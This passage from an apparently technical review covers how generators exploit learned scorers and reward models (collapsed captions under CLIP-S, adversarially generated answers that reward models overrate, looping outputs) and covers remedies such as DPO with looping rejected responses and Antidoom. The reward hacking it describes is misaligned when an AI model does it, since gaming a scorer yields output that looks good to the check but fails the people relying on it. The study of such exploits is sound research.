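Captions from the two models worked best, and adding artificial ones made the result worse. The artificial examples may have contributed very little. Training on PAC-S, which was itself trained without bad examples of this kind, gives a CIDEr of 40.7 with the same encoder, close to the 41.2 in the first row. The comparison does not include a version of Self-Cap trained without any bad examples, which would settle the question.

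This seems to conflict with the success of Cho and colleagues' artificial examples. With RN50, their repaired model had a CIDEr of 71.0, close to Self-Cap's 72.0, and a lower Rep-1, at 1.54. The reason may be that Cho and colleagues used the examples to train a separate grammar score, which counts in full for every caption, while Self-Cap mixes them into the similarity score, which covers both wording and content. The captioning models also differed in size, so this is a guess.

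### Adding good captions instead

A scorer can also improve without seeing any degenerate text. *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues, 2024) introduces PAC-S++, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on COCO's human captions and on extra pairs of matching images and captions. To make the extra pairs, an image generator drew a new picture for each human caption, and a captioning model wrote a new caption for each photograph. The researchers blamed CLIP's faults on noisy web text and expected cleaner examples to correct them.

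The next table shows results with the ViT-B/32 encoder. Its last column gives the share of captions that end on a word such as "a" or "with", as if cut off. The "reference-based" rewards combine similarity to the image with similarity to the closest human caption.

| Reward | CIDEr | CLIP-S | Rep-1 | Cut-off endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 112.4 | 0.755 | 1.47 | 0.3% |
| CIDEr | 129.6 | 0.751 | 1.32 | 24.7% |
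| CLIP-S | 1.1 | 0.844 | 12.23 | 99.2% |
| PAC-S++ | 36.3 | 0.813 | 5.13 | 0.7% |
| Reference-based CLIP-S | 92.5 | 0.799 | 2.57 | 0.3% |
| Reference-based PAC-S++ | 109.1 | 0.784 | 1.79 | 0.3% |

Training the scorer on good examples alone fixed the cut-off endings but left repetition at more than three times its original level. Self-Cap, with an encoder of the same type, reached a CIDEr of 81.4 and a Rep-1 of 2.63, so the bad examples appear to have helped.

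Including the human reference in the reward had an even larger effect, raising CIDEr from 1.1 to 92.5 without any change to CLIP itself. However, CIDEr also measures closeness to human captions, so it tends to favour such a reward. According to the description of Self-Cap, its two source models also had reference-based rewards. Their captions were therefore probably much less damaged than those of a model trained on CLIP-S alone, and it is not yet known what the worst captions would contribute to the method.

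The CIDEr row shows that models can also exploit a formula without learned parts. About a quarter of the captions from the model optimised against CIDEr stopped early, as in "Three people sitting on a bench on a."

PAC-S++ agrees with human ratings only slightly better than CLIP-S does. On one set of expert ratings, its rank correlation was 54.5 on a 100-point scale, compared with 51.2 for CLIP-S. Yet models optimised against the two scorers produced very different captions. A scorer's agreement with people on existing captions is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work under optimisation.

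### Leaving the scorer as it is

The generator can also avoid the collapse while the scorer keeps its faults. Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, adapted the DPO loss to captioning under the name DiCO. The captioning model writes five captions for an image. The one with the highest CLIP-based score becomes the winner $s_w$, and the other four become losers $s_1,\dots,s_4$. The loss is

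$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\rho(s_w)-\beta\sum_{i=1}^{4}\gamma_i\log\rho(s_i)\Big)\Big]$$

where $\rho$ is again a caption's probability relative to the starting model. The weights $\gamma_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for losers that scored further below the winner. As in DPO, the starting model acts as an anchor.

All the models in this comparison use RN50, and the figures come from the same research group's tests. That group measured a CLIP-S of 0.779 for the model with the grammar score, slightly below the 0.793 that Cho and colleagues reported.

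| Method | CIDEr | CLIP-S | Rep-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 109.8 | 0.743 | 1.52 |
| CLIP-S reward | 3.1 | 0.804 | 11.76 |
| PAC-S reward | 32.2 | 0.799 | 5.45 |
| CLIP-S and grammar score | 71.0 | 0.779 | 1.54 |
| Self-Cap | 72.0 | 0.780 | 2.71 |
| DiCO with CLIP-S | 78.9 | 0.815 | 1.58 |
| DiCO with PAC-S | 79.8 | 0.797 | 2.05 |

DiCO used an uncorrected scorer and did better than Self-Cap on all three measures. A language model trained to detect errors classified 96.1% of DiCO's captions as grammatical, compared with 24.7% for the model trained on CLIP-S by the older method. Replacing CLIP-S with PAC-S made a large difference under the older method and almost none under DiCO, so the quality of the scorer seems to matter less when training keeps the captioning model close to its starting point.

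The scorer still overrates some broken captions, and the protection against them depends on $\beta$. With the largest values tested, CIDEr stayed above 100 and the CLIP-based scores rose less. With smaller values, the captioning model moved further from its starting point and CIDEr fell. The researchers chose $\beta = 0.2$ as a compromise.

PPO training against CLIP-S with the ViT-L/14 encoder failed in a different way. CIDEr dropped to 2.3, but CLIP-S also dropped, from 0.758 to 0.732. Exploiting the scorer should have raised CLIP-S, so this looks more like unstable training.

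People compared captions from DiCO, which was trained on PAC-S, with captions from other methods on 1,000 images. Asked which caption would be more helpful to someone who couldn't see the image, they chose Cho and colleagues' collapsed model over DiCO 11.2% of the time and the repaired model over DiCO 41.3% of the time, with ties counted as half. This is indirect human evidence that the grammar score worked. DiCO probably had a stronger image encoder in this test, which would account for some of its lead.

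None of the captioning repairs fully restored CIDEr without human captions in the reward. They also covered only one round. Self-Cap's retrained scorer may have new faults, and finding them would require optimising against it for longer, until the captions deteriorated again.

### Searching for answers that fool a reward model

Researchers working on chatbot reward models have run such further rounds. For Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, the first problem was to find enough bad text. They tried optimising a chatbot against a reward model for three times the usual number of steps, but its answers were often still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. They therefore trained a separate model, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, to write answers that one reward model would overrate. Its reward was

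$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_1$ is the reward model under attack and $R_2$ is a second reward model. $T(x)$ is the average $R_1$ score of ordinary answers to the prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that an answer scoring below $T(x)$ always gets a lower reward than one scoring above it. With $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, the reward is highest for answers that score above average on $R_1$ and very low on $R_2$.

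The attack worked on three of the best reward models on RewardBench. It counted as a success when the reward model scored the attacking answer above one that human judges considered better.

| Reward model | Successful attacks | Example of an overrated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | The prompt repeated back |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | Long text with gibberish in the middle |
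| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | Text without punctuation |

The faults were largely specific to each model. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, and attacks transferred only weakly where the Skywork model was involved. A fixed collection of bad examples would therefore miss many faults. LLM judges also missed some. Llama 405B judged only 24% of attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model successful, while people judged 83% successful.

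To repair their own 8-billion-parameter reward models, Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, labelled the ordinary answer as chosen and the attack as rejected, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. These pairs supply the contrast between sound and degenerate text that ordinary preference data lack. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked that one too.

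No person checked the labels. The method assumes that an answer is bad if $R_2$ rates it far lower than $R_1$ does. The human judgements suggest that this is usually but not always right. Using well over 1,000 pairs made the final chatbot worse, possibly because the attacks resembled one another and the reward model overfitted to them.

Chatbots trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. Their best quality in the researchers' simulated setting was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a wider margin for error in deciding when to stop training. This took three times as much computing, 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the repair would hardly have shown up on an ordinary benchmark.

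### Several rounds of retraining

Collecting new preferences on the generator's current output, which Gao and colleagues did not test, takes less work because it needs no attacker. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this with small Pythia models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest generator answered 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the answers, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy. They then optimised a 410-million-parameter generator against the proxy for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty.

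In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, though most methods gained little after the third. Training the proxy on the preferences from all rounds worked better than using only the newest preferences or a sample of constant size. Larger proxies, with 160 million parameters, did better still.

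Results were also most reliable when each round's generator started from the original model. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's generator, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its output had become less varied, so a better reward model had little to reinforce. Repairing the scorer may therefore do little to help a generator that has already collapsed. Self-Cap avoids this problem by training a fresh captioning model.

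New exploits appeared after retraining, though they became harder to find. Bukharin and colleagues' attack still succeeded against the reward model from the first round of repair but failed after the second. That result covers only one kind of attack, which cannot find text that both reward models overrate. In every round of Wolf and colleagues' runs, the proxy's scores again diverged from the gold model's at high KL divergence. They did not examine the text, so it is unclear whether later generators were exploiting new faults or old ones.

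Repeated retraining could also hide a fault. Wang and colleagues argue that a generator and a scorer that keep adapting to each other often end up with the same blind spots. The shrinking gap in the four-round experiment does not rule this out, although it seems to be evidence against it. The gold model there both labelled the training data and judged the results, so any errors that the proxies had learned from it would not show up in the gap.

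## Degenerate outputs as rejected responses

Correcting a scorer does not change the generator until the generator is retrained. A more direct approach is to use the generator's own degenerate outputs as the rejected responses in its preference pairs, so that DPO makes them less probable relative to the chosen responses.

If a learned scorer labels the pairs, text that it overrates becomes the chosen response, and training makes that text more common. In pairs labelled by BLEURT, for example, the German hotel review would probably have been chosen over many sound translations. RLRF has the same weakness, because it rejects a looping document only if the ranker puts it last. A separate rule therefore has to identify the degenerate text and override the scorer.

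### Overriding the judge

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (2026) describes a training recipe that uses looping responses as rejected responses. The model has 1.2 billion parameters, runs on a phone, and writes out its reasoning before it answers. For each prompt, the developers sampled five responses from the model and generated a sixth by greedy decoding. A language model then scored all six, and the highest-scoring response became the chosen one. If any of the six looped, a looping response became the rejected one, whatever its score. Otherwise, the lowest-scoring response was rejected.

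With six responses per prompt, at least one is likely to loop. At a loop rate of 15%, 62% of prompts ($1 - 0.85^6$) would have at least one looping response if responses looped independently. The real share was probably lower, because loops cluster on hard prompts.

Liquid AI measured the loop rate on a set of representative prompts after each stage of training.

| Stage | Responses that loop |
|---|---|
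| Mid-training, which included written reasoning | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning | 14.98% |
| DPO with loops rejected | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

Fine-tuning on good examples barely changed the rate of looping. DPO then removed 71% of the loops, and reinforcement learning removed 92% of the rest. Early in the reinforcement learning, the developers penalised repeated word sequences. That stage also rewarded correct answers, and the final model merges many separately trained checkpoints, so the penalty may not account for all of the last drop.

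It is also unclear how much the override contributed to the drop under DPO. If the judge already gave loops the lowest scores, the rule changed few labels. Liquid AI doesn't report how often the rule overruled the judge or what happened without it. The rule as described also determines only which response is rejected. If the judge gave its highest score to a loop, that loop could still be chosen unless another check removed it. A stricter version would exclude every looping response before the judge picks a winner.

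Such a rule can catch only outputs that a program can recognise. A loop detector would miss a fluent stock answer, so the judge's label would remain unchanged. Developers have tested this remedy mainly on loops and other repetition, so it is unclear how well it would work on universal outputs.

### Pairs built from an archive of loops

Kutalev and Markoff had earlier built a set of pairs in which every rejected response was repetitive. They took the idea from the 2024 report on DeepSeek LLM, an early DeepSeek model. They used a rule to identify the repetitive responses, so they didn't need a judge to label the pairs.

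They searched an archive of their own models' responses for three patterns:

- a string of more than 20 characters that occurs at least seven times
- a string of more than 100 characters that occurs at least twice in a row
- repetition that continues until the model runs out of context, which they call a cycle

For the same requests, they also generated responses without any of these patterns and used them as the chosen responses. This gave about 40,000 pairs.

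The archive held responses from several models, but Kutalev and Markoff wanted pairs that resembled the output of the model they were about to train. They measured the perplexity of each response under that model and kept a pair only if both responses fell below a limit, set so that 95% of the model's own responses to the same type of task would pass. This left about 7,000 pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6,000 for a 29-billion-parameter one.

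This filter was probably less selective for the rejected responses than for the chosen ones. Long loops have a low perplexity under most language models, as the tests with appended copies showed, so even a loop that the model would never have written could pass.

| Model | Cycles before DPO | Cycles after | Repetitions before | Repetitions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.19% | 0.42% | 11.7% | 3.55% |
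| 29 billion parameters | 9.41% | 2.42% | 20.43% | 8.71% |

Repetitions fell by 70% in the smaller model and 57% in the larger one, and cycles fell by 81% and 74%. The test used requests that tend to provoke repetition, so both would be less common in ordinary use.

Kutalev and Markoff chose training settings that did not lower scores on standard benchmarks, such as tests of arithmetic and general knowledge. But they report no comparison of response quality for the models trained against repetition. A response that avoided repetition by stopping early or going off topic would have counted as a success.

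### Loops in scanned pages

Loops are a problem for companies that transcribe documents in bulk, because each one runs until it reaches the token limit and slows the other pages being processed. Cardoso and colleagues calculated that replacing the looping transcriptions in one of their datasets with ones of average duration would have cut total processing time by 42%. They used DPO mainly to prevent such loops.

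To build the pairs, the researchers collected five transcriptions of each of 23,726 pages. Four came from fine-tuned models and the fifth was the reference transcription. A large vision-language model scored each transcription against the page, from 0 to 1,000, for completeness, precision, formatting and adherence to the required output structure. The researchers averaged the four scores and compared every transcription of a page with every other, which gave 237,260 possible pairs.

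They discarded a pair if both transcriptions scored below 800. They also required the two scores to differ by at least 200 points if the higher one reached 900, and by at least 400 otherwise. The higher-scoring transcription became the chosen response. These rules left 49,170 pairs.

Cardoso and colleagues deliberately kept degenerate transcriptions as rejected responses, unless the same transcription was the chosen response in another pair. Unlike Liquid AI, they did not overrule the judge, so a loop became a rejected response only if the judge scored it well below another transcription. The judge was given the page, and it probably gave most loops low scores.

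The paper does not report how many of the rejected transcriptions were degenerate, but the number can be roughly estimated. The four models produced about 95,000 transcriptions, and the stronger fine-tuned models looped on about 1% to 1.6% of test pages. At that rate, between 950 and 1,500 of the transcriptions would contain loops. Even if each of these appeared in the maximum of four pairs, only about a tenth of the pairs would include one. The other pairs trained the generators to prefer a better transcription to a worse one.

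The researchers used these pairs to train five models that they had already fine-tuned on transcriptions, and tested them on 496 other pages. The score is the average of the Levenshtein ratio and BLEU.

| Model | Looping pages before DPO | Looping pages after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 (1.61%) | 1 (0.20%) | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 (1.01%) | 2 (0.40%) | 0.928 | 0.927 |
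| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 (1.61%) | 5 (1.01%) | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 (3.23%) | 7 (1.41%) | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 80 (16.13%) | 20 (4.03%) | 0.640 | 0.654 |

The reduction of "up to 87.6%" that Cardoso and colleagues highlight is the fall from eight looping pages to one in the first row. Chance alone would produce a change this lopsided about 2% to 4% of the time, depending on whether the last looping page was one of the original eight. The changes for olmOCR and the larger Qwen model are much weaker evidence, because each amounts to three pages, and three pages changing by chance would all change in the same direction a quarter of the time. For olmOCR, the researchers also give a rate of 0.60% after DPO, which would be three pages instead of two. Gemma's improvement is too large to be chance, and the fall in the rate across all five models is further evidence of a real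 effect.

The smaller Qwen model looped less often but became less accurate. Nine fewer looping pages should have raised its average score by up to 0.015, but the score fell by 0.026, so its transcriptions of other pages must have got worse. Nanonets-OCR2-3B, which has the same architecture, improved on both measures, perhaps because it had learned general transcription before this project.

Gemma's own loops probably did not contribute to its improvement. The researchers took the transcriptions from four models that had done well after fine-tuning, and Gemma had the lowest score of the five in the table. If Gemma was not among the four, it either learned to avoid loops from other models' loops or improved because of the good transcriptions.

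### The same pairs in reverse

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, a study of how training changes a network's internals. They trained one Llama-3.1-8B model to reject loops and another to prefer them, using the same pairs.

The researchers started from a fixed collection of about 756,000 instructions with repetitive responses. For each response, a program found where the repetition began and kept the text up to the end of the first copy of the repeated passage. A larger Llama model, told not to repeat the opening, then continued from that point to produce a repaired response roughly as long as the original. They did not check whether the repaired responses were free of repetition.

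To train models away from repetition, Wang and colleagues used the repaired response as the chosen one and the repetitive response as the rejected one. To train models towards repetition, they swapped the labels. They also fine-tuned models to imitate either the repetitive or the repaired responses, then applied DPO to those models in the same direction.

They measured both the probability that the model assigned to existing repetitive text, apparently averaged over tokens, and the amount of repetition in text that the model wrote, based on repeated three-character sequences. The usual rep-3 instead counts sequences of words or tokens.

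| Training | Probability of repetitive text | Repetition in generated text |
|---|---|---|
| DPO towards repetition | 0.918 | 0.403 |
| DPO away from repetition | 0.885 | 0.434 |
| Imitation of repetitive text | 0.968 | 0.723 |
| The same, then DPO towards repetition | 0.967 | 0.942 |
| Imitation of repaired text | 0.920 | 0.372 |
| The same, then DPO away from repetition | 0.596 | 0.565 |

DPO against repetition lowered the probability of the repetitive text, but the model's own writing was slightly more repetitive than after DPO in favour of it. The contrast is sharper in the last two rows, where DPO cut the probability of repetitive text from 0.920 to 0.596 for the model that had learned to imitate repaired text, while repetition in that model's own output rose from 0.372 to 0.565.

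A model trained with DPO can become less likely to write one set of repetitive texts and still write others, because the loss does not determine the probability of text outside the preference pairs. In this case, non-repetitive text also became less likely (the model's perplexity on it rose from 3.52 to 3.87), so some of the probability must have gone to text outside both groups.

The measure of generated repetition may exaggerate the problem. Ordinary English repeats many three-character sequences, such as "the" and "ing", and longer texts repeat more of them. Wang and colleagues do not report the length of the outputs or a loop rate, so the increase could partly reflect longer responses. They also give no repetition figure for the original model before training, so it is unclear whether DPO from that model increased or reduced repetition overall.

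The DPO runs were also short, each lasting 60 steps of 128 pairs, or 7,680 pairs, about 1% of the collection. Kutalev and Markoff used a similar number of pairs for their smaller model, but they selected pairs to resemble the model's own output. In some of their other DPO runs, they also went through suitable data more than once. The difference in results could come from the data, the training settings or the repetition measure.

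### Training only the token that starts a loop

DPO treats a loop as one long response, although the important choice is where the repetition begins. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. When training lowers that sum, it pushes down each token's logit (its raw score) in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability.

Suppose the token that starts a loop has a probability of 0.4, so the push on it is 0.6. Because repetition is self-reinforcing, the loop might then run for 2,000 tokens that each have a probability of 0.99. The push on each of those tokens is only 0.01, but together they add up to 20, more than 30 times the push on the token that started the loop. Most of the training signal therefore goes to tokens that continue the loop.

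Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a method called Antidoom that trains only the starting token. It works as follows:

1. The model responds at low temperature to prompts that tend to cause loops.
2. A program flags a response if a passage occurs at least four times and the repetition covers at least 60 characters.
3. The program finds the first token of the first repeat. If the model keeps writing "Wait, let me reconsider", this is the second "Wait". That token becomes the rejected one.
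4. From the model's own most probable alternatives at that point, the program keeps up to 20 plausible tokens as the chosen ones.
5. Training raises the chosen tokens relative to the rejected one.

The last step is Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which resembles DPO but compares single tokens that follow the same text. It uses several chosen tokens to avoid replacing one overused word with another. A penalty also keeps the logits close to their original values. This penalty is looser for the chosen and rejected tokens than for the rest of the vocabulary, so the model can change its preference at the start of a loop without changing much else.

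The tokens that start loops are often useful elsewhere. In an early version of a model with 2.6 billion parameters, "the" started 11.4% of the loops, "So" 4.5%, "Alternatively" 3.2% and "Wait" 2.6%. A model that could no longer write "Wait" might fail to correct its mistakes. Suppressing the most common tokens too strongly made the model reason worse, so the developers limited how much those tokens influenced training.

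| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B, early version | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, greedy decoding | 22.9% | 1% |

Scores on reasoning tests also rose for both models, which suggests that many responses that used to loop now reached an answer. A loop detector alone could not show this, because it is only a proxy for quality and a model could satisfy it by rewording each repeat. The developers attribute the whole improvement to the reduction in loops, since the training data contained no new mathematics or programming.

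After the training, both models scored best at low temperatures, and their scores fell as the temperature approached 1. Before the training, the early LFM2.5 model had scored better at higher temperatures because it looped less often. People may therefore usually prefer higher temperatures for reasoning models partly because greedy decoding causes loops.

The method takes little enough compute for routine use. For the 2.6-billion-parameter model, collecting 20,000 training examples took about an hour on eight processors, and training took one to two hours on one processor. One round can expose other tokens that start loops elsewhere, so Liquid AI sometimes repeats the procedure. The developers also stop training early, because longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops.

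FTPO has also been used to train larger models. The developers of K2 Horizon, an open family of language models, used a short FTPO stage on the small models to remove degenerate repetition. *Jais 3*, which adapts that family to Arabic in sizes from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, applies FTPO just before reinforcement learning. The developers have published checkpoints from before and after the FTPO stage, so other researchers can measure its effect separately from that of reinforcement learning.

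### The missing control

Measuring how much the looping rejected responses contribute would require training the same generator on the same number of pairs, with only ordinary rejected responses. None of Liquid AI, Kutalev and Markoff, Cardoso and colleagues, or Wang and colleagues report a loop rate for such a run. Self-Cap, the captioning method that used bad captions to retrain the scorer, also lacked a similar comparison.

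The omission matters because every chosen response in a preference pair is also an example of how to write. If the chosen responses contain no loops, the loop rate could fall even when the rejected responses contain no loops either. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the run that trained the model to imitate repaired text produced the least repetition of the six. That run used ten times as many examples as the DPO runs and a learning rate 20 times as high, so it does not show that imitation is the better method. At Liquid AI, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning lowered the loop rate by less than one percentage point.

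Kutalev and Markoff already had the models needed for a partial control, because in other experiments they had applied DPO to the same 7-billion-parameter model using ordinary preferences. One run used about 11,000 human-labelled pairs of the model's own responses, and the trained model beat the original by 64 to 36 in side-by-side comparisons. Testing it on the requests that provoke repetition would have shown how far ordinary DPO reduces loops, but they report no loop rate for it.

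Without this control, the strength of the evidence depends on what else the model could have learned from the pairs. Cardoso and colleagues' pairs are the hardest to interpret, because most of them probably contained no loop. Liquid AI's DPO data mixed loops with ordinary rejected responses. In Kutalev and Markoff's data, every rejected response was repetitive, so the contrast was cleaner, but the model could still have learned from the chosen responses.

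Antidoom provides the clearest evidence that rejecting the start of a loop works. Its training examples contain no complete good answers to imitate, only single tokens to which the model already assigned a reasonable probability, so general improvement from better examples cannot explain the fall in looping from 22.9% to 1%. The remaining possibility is that any small disturbance to common words such as "So" and "Wait" breaks up loops, which a run trained on randomly selected positions would rule out.

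Theory also gives good reason to expect loops to be more useful than ordinary rejected responses. If neither response in a pair loops, the loss contains no term for the probability of a loop, and any effect on loops is indirect. If the rejected response is a loop, the loss penalises its probability directly. The reversed-pairs experiment shows why researchers still need to check what the model writes after training.

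### Loops without a scorer behind them

Most of the loops in these experiments came from likelihood training, in which a model learns to predict text, rather than from maximising a proxy score. Liquid AI's small reasoning model already had a loop rate of 14.98% when its preference training began. Kutalev and Markoff and Cardoso and colleagues all started from models that had been through supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3.5-4B is a possible exception, because it was already a finished model when Liquid AI applied Antidoom.

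In the transcription results, likelihood training alone changed the loop rate substantially. Qwen2.5-VL-3B looped on 0.60% of pages before fine-tuning and 3.23% afterwards. DPO lowered the rate to 1.41%, which was still above the original. Gemma's rate fell from 33.96% to 16.13% with full fine-tuning but rose to 52.02% when the researchers trained only a small set of added weights.

These experiments therefore tested the remedy under favourable conditions, with no sign that a scorer was pushing the generator towards loops. A scorer that favoured loops could undo the improvement. At Liquid AI, DPO reduced the loop rate from 14.98% to 4.32%, cutting the odds of a loop by a factor of 3.9. Under the KL-penalised objective, with the DPO model as the new reference, a score advantage of $\beta \log 3.9$ for loops would restore the old rate. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is only 0.14 points. Antidoom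 reduced the rate from 22.9% to 1%, cutting the odds by a factor of about 29, but an advantage of 0.34 points would reverse this.

In Liquid AI's recipe, the reinforcement learning that followed DPO included a penalty for repetition, so it also discouraged loops, and the loop rate fell further. None of these experiments tested the remedy directly by continuing to optimise after DPO against a scorer known to overrate loops, such as one based on a language model's probabilities.

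## When rejected samples fail or cause new degeneration

A generator can learn to reject bad text without learning to write good text. In the reversed-pairs experiment, Wang and colleagues used DPO to make repetitive responses less probable, but one of their models became more repetitive. The gradient of the DPO loss shows how this can happen.

### The DPO gradient

For one preference pair, let the margin be

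$$u = \beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)$$

where $\rho$ is again a response's probability relative to the reference model. The loss is $-\log \sigma(u)$, and its derivative with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model stays fixed, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

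Training raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one by updating the same weights, so lowering the rejected response's probability can also lower the chosen response's.

The loss does not penalise a fall in the chosen response's probability, because it depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose both responses start with a log-probability of −10, and training takes the chosen one to −12 and the rejected one to −20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin grows from 0 to 0.8 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37. But the chosen response is now about seven times ($e^2$) less likely, and the probability lost by both responses has gone to other texts.

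*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss can approach zero whatever the chosen response's probability, as long as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. Because the loss depends on the logarithms of these probabilities, it is also more sensitive to changes in the smaller one. If the rejected response is 100 times less probable than the chosen one, a small decrease in its probability lowers the loss 100 times as much as an equal increase in the chosen response's probability.

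The weight $\sigma(-u)$ shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues tested a version without this weight, in which the push to lower $\log \pi_\theta(y_l)$ never fades because that quantity has no lower limit. When the model trained this way was asked to summarise a Reddit post about a girl who didn't answer messages, it wrote "girl" and then "when" over and over.

DPO keeps the factor, but it can still favour repetition. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves this for a very simple generator that picks each word independently of the others. Training moves probability to texts that contain only the words that most distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one. Take a vocabulary of four equally likely words, with "the cat sat" as the chosen response and "the dog sat" as the rejected one. The shared words cancel, so DPO only raises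 the score of "cat" and lowers that of "dog". Once each score has moved by 3, the probability of "the cat sat" falls from 1.6% to 0.2% and that of "cat cat cat" rises to 75%, even though neither response in the pair repeats a word. Real language models take the preceding words into account, so they need not collapse like this.

### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen responses' average log-probability during such training. The fall is harmless if the probability goes to equally good responses, such as "yes" in place of "Yes".

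To study the effect in isolation, they trained models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
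| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

In all the harmful cases, the chosen and rejected answers had similar meanings. A language model represents each token as a vector, and Razin and colleagues prove that the tokens that gain most have vectors that align with the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chosen token "No" is (−1, 1), the rejected token "Never" is (−1.5, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1), where the first coordinate stands for agreement. Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels the negative meaning they share and leaves (0.5, 1), which aligns with "Yes" (their inner product is 1.5).

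For longer responses, the researchers derived a similarity score,

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

Here $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the network's internal vectors over all positions in the chosen and rejected responses. They sorted public preference data by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The chosen responses' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. Edit distance, a simpler measure of similarity, did not predict the fall.

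In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between the vectors of the chosen and rejected responses were positive, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score. A loop that runs to the token limit is usually much longer than the chosen response, so cutting it off after a few copies might reduce displacement, though Razin and colleagues did not test loops.

They also found displacement in full-length responses. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two responses from a chatbot and labelled refusals as preferred over compliance. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected similarity raised the refusal rate instead.

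### The squeezing effect

A related account covers what happens to the rest of the vocabulary when training pushes down a single token. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call it the squeezing effect. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $z_i$ its logit, a step of size one against token $y$ changes the logits by

$$z_i \;\to\; z_i + p_i \;\;(i \neq y), \qquad z_y \;\to\; z_y + p_y - 1$$

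Every other token's logit rises by an amount equal to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains most. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, less likely tokens can lose probability. The table shows this for three tokens, A, B and C.

| Token pushed down | A, B, C before | A, B, C after |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.03 |
| C, when already rare | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.65, 0.34, 0.002 |
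| A | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.12 |

In the top row, token B loses probability although training did not target it, and this loss accounts for a third of A's gain. When C is already rare, its probability can't fall much further, and about 85% of A's gain comes from B. Pushing down the most likely token instead makes both alternatives more likely.

Ren and Sutherland prove that when training pushes down one token's probability, the most likely of the other tokens always gains probability. In a test with 50 classes, they pushed down a class whose probability was about 0.00001. The most likely class gained probability and the others lost it, including three that had been fairly likely.

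They then trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs written by people or other models. During DPO, the log-probability of every kind of response they tracked fell, including rewordings of the chosen one. To find where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen response. That total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

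When a model's top choices are nearly certain, sampling produces much the same text as greedy decoding. Greedy decoding often produces loops, so Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing may explain repetition after DPO. Their measurements support the claim that squeezing makes the top choices nearly certain. However, they took these measurements on existing responses and did not count loops in the text the models generated.

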